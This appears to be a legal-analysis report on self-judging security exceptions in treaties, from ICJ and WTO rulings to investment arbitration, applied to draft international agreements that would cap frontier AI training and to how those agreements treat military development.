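The GATT panel on the 1985 American embargo against Nicaragua had no mandate to examine the security claim behind it. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, could examine that claim under a different treaty, and in 1986 it ruled that the embargo was not necessary for American security.

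### Clauses without "it considers"

Nicaragua's case was mainly about the use of force. The United States had armed and trained the contras, who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. But Nicaragua also relied on a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. It allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests, and it let the Court decide disputes about how to interpret the treaty.

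The Court compared this wording with Article XXI of the GATT, which already contained the phrase "considers necessary" when the two countries signed their treaty. Because they did not use that phrase, the Court held that it could decide whether the risk to American security interests was reasonable, and whether the measures were "not merely useful" but necessary (paragraphs 222 to 224).

The Court found that mining ports and attacking oil installations could not possibly be necessary. President Reagan had justified the embargo on 1 May 1985 by declaring Nicaragua's policies an extraordinary threat, but those policies had been the same for four years, and the Court saw no evidence of why they had become a threat that May. This reasoning is a little harsh, since a government may put up with a threat for years before it acts. However, the United States had stopped taking part in the case, so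 it was not there to explain the timing.

The comparison with the GATT supports the American argument at the WTO, because it implies that a court would have less power over a clause with the word "considers". But the Court was not interpreting the GATT, and it did not say how much less power a court would have.

The 1955 Treaty of Amity between the United States and Iran has an almost identical security clause. In October 1987 a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. It attacked more platforms in April 1988, after an American warship struck a mine. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to two that the security clause did not justify the attacks.

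The United States had asked for "a measure of discretion" when a party applies the clause in good faith. The Court avoided that question. Because the attacks were a use of armed force, the Court tested them against the law of self-defence, under which the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" (paragraph 73). It assessed necessity largely from the United States' own conduct. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and its navy had attacked one platform merely as a "target of opportunity". A court can use evidence like this without second-guessing intelligence reports.

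Iran still lost the case, even though the United States' security defence had failed. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* explains that the attacks had not affected freedom of commerce between the two countries, which Iran said the United States had violated. The United States therefore had not needed a security defence.

### The later rulings on the US–Iran treaty

The question the Court avoided in 2003 arose again in a dispute over frozen assets. In 2012 the United States blocked all property of the Iranian government and Iranian banks within its reach. It argued that the freeze protected it against terrorism, arms trafficking and Iran's missile programme. It had first argued that the security clause barred the Court's jurisdiction, but the Court ruled in 2019 that the clause was only a possible defence on the merits.

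The International Court of Justice rejected that defence in *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023). The United States had cited an earlier case, *Djibouti v. France*, in which the Court gave a state wide discretion over its own security. The Court replied that the treaty in that case contained the verb "consider" and the 1955 treaty did not (paragraph 107). The United States therefore had to show that the freeze was necessary. The Court was willing to assume that the United States had some discretion, but said that it "cannot content itself with the latter's assertions" (paragraph 108).

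The United States' own executive order counted most against it. The order cited the practices of Iranian banks, weak controls on money laundering and risks to the financial system as reasons for the freeze, and did not mention security. Reasons that a government gives at the time are usually better evidence than reasons its lawyers give later. But future orders may not provide such evidence, because officials who know that a court will read an order can easily add a paragraph on security.

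The United States also relied on an exception for measures "regulating the production of or traffic in arms". The Court limited this to a state's rules on its own arms production and trade, and on arms exports to or imports from the other party. It found that cutting off money Iran might spend on missiles was too indirect (paragraph 102). The GATT uses the phrase "relating to" the traffic in arms, which is broader than "regulating" it, so a WTO panel would not have to be as strict.

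According to the Lieber Institute's *ICJ Ruling on Iran’s Proxy War*, the Court ordered the United States to compensate Iran for harm to Iranian companies, but the State Department called the ruling a major victory because Iran did not recover its central bank's frozen assets.

Iran brought another case under the same treaty after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions in 2018. In *Alleged violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the International Court of Justice unanimously refused to dismiss the case on the basis of the security clause. The Court rejected two American objections outright and left the other two for the merits stage, according to a law-firm note, Fietta's *ICJ dismisses US preliminary objections in Iran v. United States*.

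The United States ended both treaties. It gave notice to Nicaragua in 1985. In October 2018, it announced that it was leaving the treaty with Iran, on the day the Court ordered it to ease some of the new sanctions. A clause that a court can fully review may restrain a state only while it is willing to stay in the treaty.

### *Djibouti v. France*: review of a self-judging clause

The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008) judgment shows most clearly what a court can do when a clause lets the state decide for itself whether the exception applies. Bernard Borrel, a French judge working in Djibouti, died there in 1995. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for the 35-volume file of the French investigation into his death. A 1986 convention required the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but under Article 2(c) a state could refuse if it "considers"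 that helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

The French investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused to hand over the file in February 2005. She explained in an internal decision that it contained intelligence documents which the ministries had declassified for the French courts alone, and that sharing them with a foreign government would endanger French agents. Nobody gave Djibouti these reasons, and in June the French ambassador wrote only that "we are not in a position to comply with this request".

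Djibouti accepted that the clause was self-judging, but argued that France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. The Court agreed that France had "a very considerable discretion" and that good faith limited it. In practice, France had to show that its reasons for refusing were of a kind that Article 2 allows. The convention also required that the competent French authority make the decision (paragraph 145).

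France passed both tests. The French courts had confirmed that the decision belonged to the investigating judge, and protecting intelligence documents is plainly a security reason. The Court noted that Clément had not explained why France couldn't send the file without the sensitive pages. France's lawyers later said that the secret information ran through the whole file. The Court did not test that statement, because Clément's reasons were enough (paragraph 148).

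France failed to meet a separate duty under Article 17 of the convention, which required a state to give reasons for any refusal. The ambassador's letter gave none. France claimed that it had sent another letter in May citing Article 2(c), but could not prove it. The Court added that citing the article alone would not have been enough, and that "some brief further explanation was called for" (paragraph 152). An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. Djibouti did learn the reasons during the litigation, but that was much too late to satisfy Article 17.

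Djibouti gained very little from this, and France kept the file. The Court held that the duty to explain and the right to refuse were distinct, so France could still rely on Article 2(c). The Court reasoned that if the parties had wanted a state to lose the exception by failing to explain itself, they would have written that into the convention (paragraph 156). The International Court of Justice's press release, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), records that the finding of a breach was itself the remedy and that the Court rejected all of Djibouti's other claims.

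Under the French convention, a state that gives no explanation breaches the treaty but can still rely on the exception. At the WTO, a state that gives no explanation at all should lose the case, because the 2019 panel made explanation part of the defence.

One of the judges wanted a more demanding review. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, Keith (2008) agreed with the result but thought Clément had misused her power. She had complained that Djibouti's own investigation looked like an abuse of process and that a Djiboutian official had ignored a witness summons, but neither complaint concerned French security. She had not assessed what harm disclosing the particular documents might do. There were only 25 of them, about 50 pages in total, and the defence minister had already said he did not oppose handing over part of the file.

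Keith insisted that this kind of review does not interfere with the state's own assessment of its security, because the court checks only whether the official used the power for its proper purpose. His argument is convincing for the witness summons but less so for the lack of partial disclosure, since asking why France did not withhold 50 pages instead of 35 volumes comes close to asking whether the refusal was necessary. Keith would not have made France hand over the file. In his view, France still had to make a lawful decision on the request and might well have refused again.

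### Investment arbitration

Investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration, and many contain security clauses. The best-known cases came from Argentina's economic collapse of 2001–02. Argentina had promised investors that its gas companies could set their tariffs in dollars. When it abandoned the peso's fixed exchange rate, it converted the tariffs to pesos, which soon lost most of their value. Several American investors sued under Argentina's 1991 treaty with the United States, which allows measures "necessary" for public order or essential security interests.

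Argentina argued that the clause was self-judging, but the tribunals disagreed. They accepted that an economic crisis could threaten essential security, but split on whether this one excused Argentina. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal found the crisis severe but short of total collapse, and held Argentina liable. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), on nearly identical facts, the tribunal excused Argentina from liability for almost seventeen months of the crisis. Two of the three arbitrators in *LG&E* also sat on tribunals that rejected the same defence.

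Much of the disagreement was over the word "necessary". The *CMS* tribunal applied the strict test from general international law, under which a measure must be the only way to protect the interest and the state must not have contributed to the crisis. Few governments in an economic crisis could meet that test. The tribunal in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008) applied the milder test that WTO panels use for Article XX, and mostly accepted the defence. So removing "it considers" from a clause lets a court judge necessity, but does not determine how strict the court will be.

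Two cases over the same Indian satellite contract show how the wording of a security clause can affect the outcome. In 2005 the commercial arm of India's space agency agreed to lease satellite capacity, including valuable radio spectrum, to a company called Devas. India cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the spectrum for its armed forces, paramilitary forces, railways and other public uses. Investors from Mauritius sued under a treaty that exempts action "directed to" essential security interests. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal accepted India's security defence for the share of the spectrum reserved for military and paramilitary use, which it put at 60%, and held India liable for the rest.

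Deutsche Telekom, which had also invested in Devas, sued under India's treaty with Germany. The treaty's security clause covers restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security interests, and in 2017 the tribunal rejected India's defence entirely. The wording may not explain the whole difference, since different arbitrators heard the two cases, but a state can much more easily show that a cancellation was aimed at security than that it was necessary for security.

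### Three modern trade agreements

Newer trade agreements mostly keep "it considers necessary" and change what surrounds it. Weiler and colleagues print three examples.

The security clause in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, omits the GATT's list of circumstances, so the United States could have defended its steel tariffs under it without showing an emergency. The clause also lets each party judge what its obligations to maintain international peace require, which the GATT's clause does not.

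The European Union's agreement with Canada, which has applied provisionally since 2017, keeps the GATT's structure but widens the category of military supply. It adds services, technology and "economic activities", and covers supply to a military "or other security establishment", which could include a police force or an intelligence agency. A panel could still check whether a measure was connected to any of these.

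The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), in force since 2022 among Asian and Pacific countries including China, Japan and Australia, adds two circumstances to the security exception. One is action taken "so as to protect critical public infrastructures", such as communications, power and water systems, whether publicly or privately owned. The other is a "national emergency", which, unlike an emergency in international relations, need not involve other countries and can be declared by a government on its own. A panel could still ask whether the emergency was real, though it would probably hesitate to contradict a formal declaration.

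The EU–Canada agreement and the RCEP therefore make the exception easier to use without changing who decides whether a listed circumstance exists. A negotiator who wants more freedom to act on security grounds can lengthen the list and keep it reviewable, instead of removing the list as the USMCA did.

Some agreements go further and expressly bar review. A footnote to the security clause in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru provides that if a party invokes the clause in a dispute, the tribunal or panel "shall find that the exception applies". The American agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama have similar footnotes, and India and Singapore agreed in 2005 that arbitrators could not review the merits of their security decisions. The USMCA's security clause has no such footnote, although the United States had already used one in several agreements. A USMCA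 panel would therefore have good grounds to infer that it could at least review whether a party invoked the clause in good faith.

### A ladder of wordings

The clauses in this table run from the most to the least reviewable.

| Wording | Example | What a court did or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests | US–Iran treaty (1955) | The Court judged necessity itself and rejected the defence in 2003 and 2023 |
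| Action "directed to" protecting those interests | India–Mauritius investment treaty | The tribunal judged what the cancellation was for and accepted the defence in part |
| Action the state "considers necessary", in listed circumstances | GATT Article XXI(b); EU–Canada agreement | WTO panels judged objectively whether a GATT circumstance existed, and reviewed the state's view of its interests for good faith |
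| The same, with a longer list | RCEP | A panel could review in the same way, but more situations would qualify |
| Refusal if the state "considers" its interests at risk, with a separate duty to give reasons | Djibouti–France convention (1986) | The Court checked that the reasons fell within the clause, found that France had failed to give them to Djibouti, and let the refusal stand |
| Measures the state "considers necessary", with no list and no such duty | USMCA | A panel could review good faith |
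| The panel "shall find that the exception applies" | US–Peru agreement (2006) | A panel could only record that the state had invoked the exception |

This ranking assumes that some court has jurisdiction. The two friendship treaties let either party bring a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but many treaties name no court. A strictly worded clause in such a treaty may be harder to enforce than a loosely worded one at the WTO.

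### What good faith can catch

When a clause contains "it considers", good faith is the main limit on the state's discretion, and the only limit if the clause has no list. *GATT Article XXI, the Continuous Quest for Clarifying its Material Scope* (Direk, 2019) argues that whether courts may review these clauses should no longer be in dispute, but that the standard they should apply remains unclear. The cases suggest that good faith works best against measures that have nothing to do with security. The clearest example is Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. A duty to give reasons helps because a court can compare the reasons with the clause and with the government's actions.

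Proving that a government lied about its reasons is much harder. In 2023 the International Court of Justice repeated a rule from 1926 that a court cannot presume bad faith, so whoever alleges it has to prove it. In that case the United States accused Iran of abusing the treaty, and the Court required "compelling evidence". A state challenging a security measure would also have trouble getting evidence, because most of it is in the other government's files and much of it may be secret.

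A court that reviews only good faith would probably accept a sincere but reckless judgment. Suppose a government misreads satellite photographs and honestly concludes that its neighbour's fertiliser factory makes nerve gas. It cuts off all trade in fertiliser, and harvests fail in both countries. The measure would probably pass, because the government believes its security reason and the measure is connected to it. A court applying a clause that says only "necessary" could ask to see the photographs and check whether anyone had verified them.

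Some authority supports a stronger version of good faith. Keith quotes a 1997 judgment in which the Court held that good faith obliges states to apply a treaty "in a reasonable way". The *LG&E* tribunal thought that reviewing Argentina's good faith would not differ much from reviewing the substance of its defence. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the European Union proposed an intermediate test, in an argument reprinted by Weiler and colleagues. A panel would check whether the state could plausibly consider the measure necessary, and the state would have to explain why. The 2019 panel did not adopt this test.

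None of the courts and panels discussed here has rejected a measure under a self-judging clause because the state judged honestly but too carelessly. To do so, a court or panel would need to see the evidence behind the judgment, which is often what a government is least willing to show.

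## Do existing AI agreements and treaty drafts exempt military development?

Two of the best-known sets of AI rules exclude the military, but neither limits how powerful an AI system may be. The main drafts that would set such a limit also apply it to armed forces, and none has a clause like Article XXI. But the most detailed draft gives the United States and China vetoes, which could protect a secret military project almost as well as an exemption would.

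The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence and lets states exclude activities that protect their national security. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. These are scope exclusions rather than self-judging exceptions, so a defence ministry that builds a targeting system does not need to invoke an exception.

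### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft has two versions. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create a large international agency. The later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), leaves most of the checking to the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the later version as one example of a possible agreement, and Scher and colleagues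 acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

Both versions measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs while it trains a model. They set the same thresholds:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the training run in advance and accept monitoring.
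- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The ban covers models trained with much less computing than frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of computing produces more capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally call for lower thresholds than legislation does.

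A separate rule requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so owners of small clusters could not easily break the ban by accident or in secret.

### Who may exceed the limit

Neither version exempts the armed forces from the training ban. Each state promises not to train models above the limits or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, and an army laboratory is part of the state. A government could not defend such training by saying the model was only for planning supply convoys, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

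Both versions allow carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the implementing body considers safe. A carve-out can permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Military projects are not among the examples, but the list is open, so a state could apply for a military carve-out.

The two versions differ on who grants a carve-out. In the web version, it needs ten votes, two-thirds of a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote all five. In the November version, a technical body grants carve-outs, and any member of the Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, can veto them.

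In either version, a state that wants an exempt programme has to ask first, and others decide whether the programme is safe, without considering how much the state needs it for its security. Under Article XXI, a state can act without asking first, and it largely decides for itself what its security requires.

The November version also has stricter rules for medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the web version, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend that period. In the November version, American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The state must also submit all of its training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. Read literally, these rules would require the US Navy to get a Chinese inspector's signature to train a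 medium-sized model on its sonar recordings. Either military seems unlikely to accept that. A carve-out could soften the rule by creating a presumption of approval for a whole class of runs, but China could veto the carve-out too.

### Military data centres and state secrets

Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to object to any monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Article VII of their draft therefore allows the technical body to adapt its methods to how sensitive a site is for national security. A sensitive site might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still have to establish that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues concede that other states might see this special treatment as unfair.

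The draft doesn't specify who decides that a site is sensitive. A government would presumably make that claim and the technical body would have to respond, so this is where governments would raise security arguments. But the claim affects only how inspectors check the site, and does not let the state train a larger model there.

Under the MIRI draft, a military can keep its data centre closed, but it may then lose the use of the AI chips inside. If the technical body finds that the available methods cannot give enough assurance about a set of chips, the state must switch them off, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off. The 2019 panel did not decide whether a state can keep its secrets and still rely on Article XXI, but the MIRI draft resolves the equivalent question against the state.

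Other provisions require the technical body to take precautions with state and security secrets, and allow inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement. However, the draft overrides secrecy for people who report violations. It protects contractors and public officials from prosecution and dismissal, voids any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and obliges other states to offer them asylum. Many governments would consider a military engineer who exposed a secret training run a traitor, so this may be one of the hardest clauses for them to accept.

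### Inspecting the United States and China

A state that suspects another of hiding a project can request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and each state must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. A majority of the 15 council members can order an inspection in the web version, but the November version requires consensus in the Executive Council. As long as the United States and China are the Executive Council's only members, each can block an inspection on its own territory.

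Findings of a violation have the same problem, because all of the council's active decisions require consensus. The later version's text contains no military exemption, but the two governments most capable of running an exempt programme could stop the council from inspecting it or finding it in violation, while every other state would be subject to inspections and findings.

Scher and colleagues instead rely on the two rivals to watch each other. Each would use its intelligence agencies to verify compliance and would receive everything the technical body collects. No state may interfere with another's satellites and other remote sensing, or deliberately hide things from them. This is more realistic than expecting an international agency to find out more than the two countries' spies, but it works less well for a project inside a military base. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a rival's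 intelligence agencies may be unable to see into such sites, which is one of their reasons for protecting whistleblowers.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but a military might be able to hide a smaller one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification measures in eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the permitted project size falls. None of the categories of measures it compares is specific to military sites. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner.

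At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for their 16 chips, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. A cluster of 1,000, which they are not sure anyone could find, would take about twelve days. A state could therefore break the ban in a building that looks ordinary in satellite images. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same 10,000 chips more than three years, so a military that wanted to compete at the frontier would need a much bigger facility, which would be hard to hide.

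### Protective action and withdrawal

The draft also permits some uses of force. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "protective actions" to prevent it. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The acting state must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties agree not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

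The article uses "necessary" without "it considers", so a court with jurisdiction could probably judge whether an attack was necessary. But the draft does not assign that decision to any court. Instead, the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. In the November version, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, so in practice each would decide whether its own strikes were necessary.

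The only openly self-judging security clause in either version is the right to withdraw, which is worded like the supreme-interests clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. After it leaves, it can still become a target of protective actions. A state may therefore decide for itself that its security requires it to withdraw, but it can't lawfully withdraw in order to build the banned system.

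Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, a member that withdrew in this situation would have to give up its chips just as the outsider was installing its own. It would do better to stay and ask the other members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary.

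Finke also points to a ground for withdrawal that no drafter can fully rule out. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which its consent was based, if the change radically transforms its obligations. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify as such a change. A drafter could weaken that argument by mentioning the possibility in the treaty, since the members would then have foreseen it.

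### An express ban and a joint project

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) deals with the military most directly. Each state must prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and must regulate those above 10²¹. It must also ban human-level AI and superintelligence for both civilian and military purposes, regardless of how much compute they use. The MIRI draft has much the same effect because it binds the state as a whole, but Miotti's wording gives a defence ministry less room to argue that it is exempt.

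The rest of Miotti's draft is looser. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no court or council has to rule on a violation. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, whereas developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, this definition would exclude most of a modern training run from the limit. This is probably an oversight, but a government could use it to get around the ban. The MIRI draft counts operations in any format. Under Miotti's draft, a state can withdraw to protect its supreme interests on six months' notice, but must state which events it thinks have jeopardised them.

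Under some proposals, countries would build the most powerful systems jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The project would hire one or more companies to train models larger than anyone else's, and eventually to build superintelligence. To train its own model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

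The treaty text does not mention military projects, so the approval rule covers them like anything else a member trains above the limit. But the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority. The draft lists major decisions that need two-thirds, and approving a member's own training run is not among them. The United States could therefore apparently approve its own military models alone, which Canada could not do. The note warns that many of its specifics are probably wrong, so this may not be intentional. It also includes other restraints on the United States, such as giving every founding member's leadership access to kill switches in the project's data centres, but these could not shut down a separate national programme.

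| Proposal | Training limit | Who may exceed it | Military development | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web version of the MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Anyone with a carve-out, by two-thirds of a 15-member council | No exemption from the ban | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Anyone with a carve-out from the technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | No exemption, but less intrusive checks at sensitive sites | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters |
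| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody, until an international agency lifts the limit | Expressly banned | 6 months' notice, with reasons |
| Forethought | 10²⁷ FLOP outside the joint project | The project, and members with its approval | Not mentioned | No clause |

### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has adopted any of these drafts. The commitments governments are making or discussing are much looser, and most don't address military development.

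President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title does not mean that the accord is a treaty like MIRI's. The accord is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. These commitments do not cap training, so they contain no limit from which a military project could be exempted. They also would not apply to a government-run laboratory, because only companies made them. It is unclear whether the auditors will examine models that the companies supply to the Pentagon, but that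 does not mean those models are exempt.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement between states, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None of these four headings includes or excludes the armed forces. Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI would apply to armies as much as to companies if governments took it literally. But defence ministries usually ask to be excused from duties like independent checks and incident disclosure, and it is not yet clear whether the compact would exempt them.

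On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Rules of this kind would govern what weapons may do, so they could ban drones that choose their own targets and still leave the drones' owners free to train AI models of any size.

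The same is true of an understanding the United States and China reached in 2024 on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose building on it with a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They put such promises in the first stage of their plan and the limits on training in the third, which suggests they expect governments to restrict some military uses of AI well before restricting its development.

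Even talks on military use have struggled to attract the countries that matter most. In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Arms Control Today (2026) reports that the United States did not attend a three-day UN meeting on the subject that year. Between February and April, American forces had used an AI system called Maven to help pick targets in Iran.

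## What would an Article XXI-style clause do in an agreement limiting frontier AI?

A clause modelled on Article XXI would let a government exceed a limit on AI training almost whenever the model was for its armed forces. A tribunal following the 2019 ruling could check that the model was going to the military and that the government had a plausible security reason. It could not review whether the training was necessary, and the 2019 test does not cover whether the training is safe.

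### A model clause

Suppose an agreement bans training a model with more than a set amount of computing, provides for inspections of large data centres, and refers disputes to a panel with the powers of a WTO panel. The clause below adapts paragraphs (a) and (b) of Article XXI by replacing their trade terms with AI terms. It is an illustration and does not appear in any treaty or proposal.

> Nothing in this Agreement shall
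>
> (a) require a Party to furnish information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests; or
>
> (b) prevent a Party from taking any action it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests
>
> (i) relating to AI models built to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to the data from which developers derive those models;
>
> (ii) relating to AI for use in weapons, or to training of other AI models that a developer carries on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment; or
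>
> (iii) taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations.

Subparagraph (i), which covers fissionable materials, is the hardest to adapt to an AI agreement. In a trade treaty, these materials are a few dangerous products among thousands of harmless ones. Their nearest equivalent in AI is arguably frontier models, but an exception for frontier models would cover everything the agreement limits. The illustration therefore uses a much narrower class of models.

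### A defence ministry orders a training run

Country A's defence ministry pays a commercial laboratory to train a general-purpose model with ten times the permitted computing. The laboratory also sells its models to the public. Country B, a rival that is not at war with A, finds out and complains, and A relies on the clause. If the panel follows the 2019 test, the case might go like this:

| Element | Who decides | What A must disclose | Likely result |
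|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Models for designing weapons of mass destruction | Panel | The purpose of the model and the kind of data in it | Not met |
| (ii) Supply of a military | Panel | That the ministry ordered the model and will use it | Met |
| (iii) War or emergency | Panel | Which situation it means, which may be public knowledge | Uncertain |
| Essential security interests | A, in good faith | A short statement, such as "defending our networks" | Accepted |
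| Connection between the run and those interests | A, subject to the plausibility test | Enough to make the connection believable | Accepted |
| Necessity | A alone | Nothing | No review |

A would probably fail under (i). The WTO panel noted that the Appellate Body had read "relating to" in Article XX as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". Even if a general-purpose model is very capable in chemistry, that doesn't mean A ordered it for work on chemical weapons.

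Subparagraph (ii) is much easier. *A Proposed Interpretation* (Ikeda, 2021) divides the GATT version, which no panel had interpreted at the time, into two halves. The first covers arms, ammunition and "implements of war", which Ikeda takes to mean things designed or mainly used for war. That would include a semiconductor built to military specifications but not an ordinary high-performance chip. By the same logic, it includes a model that steers missiles but not a general-purpose model. The second half covers any other goods if they are traded to supply a military. A's ministry ordered the model for itself, so A meets this condition by showing the contract.

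Because A needs only one listed circumstance, it doesn't have to show an emergency. The United States lost its WTO cases over steel and Hong Kong because the panels found no emergency, and objective review of that point has been the strictest part of the test. A government that buys AI for its armed forces can satisfy (ii) every year in peacetime, even if its relations with other countries haven't worsened.

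The rest of the test is lenient. Under the 2019 ruling, a state must say more about its security interests the further its situation is from armed conflict. Ikeda argues that this sliding scale can't simply carry over to (ii), because the need to control a sensitive item doesn't depend on the level of tension. It is therefore unclear how much A would have to say. A could also point to official documents that refer to a security threat, which defence ministries routinely produce. Russia pointed out that it had adopted its 2016 restrictions under a law on threats to its security, and the panel took this as a sign that Russian leaders saw such a threat.

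B's best argument would be that A is really subsidising its AI industry. Ikeda thinks a state should be found to lack good faith if it designs a security measure partly to gain a commercial advantage, since it can hardly have considered that version necessary. If the contract lets the laboratory sell the oversized model to shoppers worldwide, a panel might reasonably ask what that has to do with defending A's networks. But Ikeda adds that a state that loses on this ground can redesign the measure with only security in mind, so A could forbid the public sales and keep the model.

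B could not argue that a smaller model, within the limit, would have defended A's networks just as well, because the clause lets A judge what is necessary. B also could not win by showing that the training run was dangerous. Article XXI protects a state's view of its own security, and its drafters were writing trade rules, so they had no reason to ask whether an exempt shipment of goods such as steel might endanger the world.

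### Developers with defence contracts

A's ministry ordered the model itself. The case is harder if a laboratory trains a model mainly for ordinary customers but also has a contract with the armed forces. The answer then depends on the words "directly or indirectly", which the drafters of the GATT added in August 1947 because of iron ore.

Australia stopped exporting iron ore to Japan in 1938, fearing that Japan would use it for weapons. As Ikeda recounts, the Australian delegate worried that the draft clause would not have allowed the ban, because the ore went first to ordinary smelting works, which were hardly a "military establishment". Australia proposed an exception for export bans that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that a country could "restrict almost anything in the world on that ground", and Canada and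 Norway also thought the wording too broad. The United States suggested adding "directly or indirectly" instead, so that the clause would cover goods that reached a military "immediately or ultimately", and Australia accepted.

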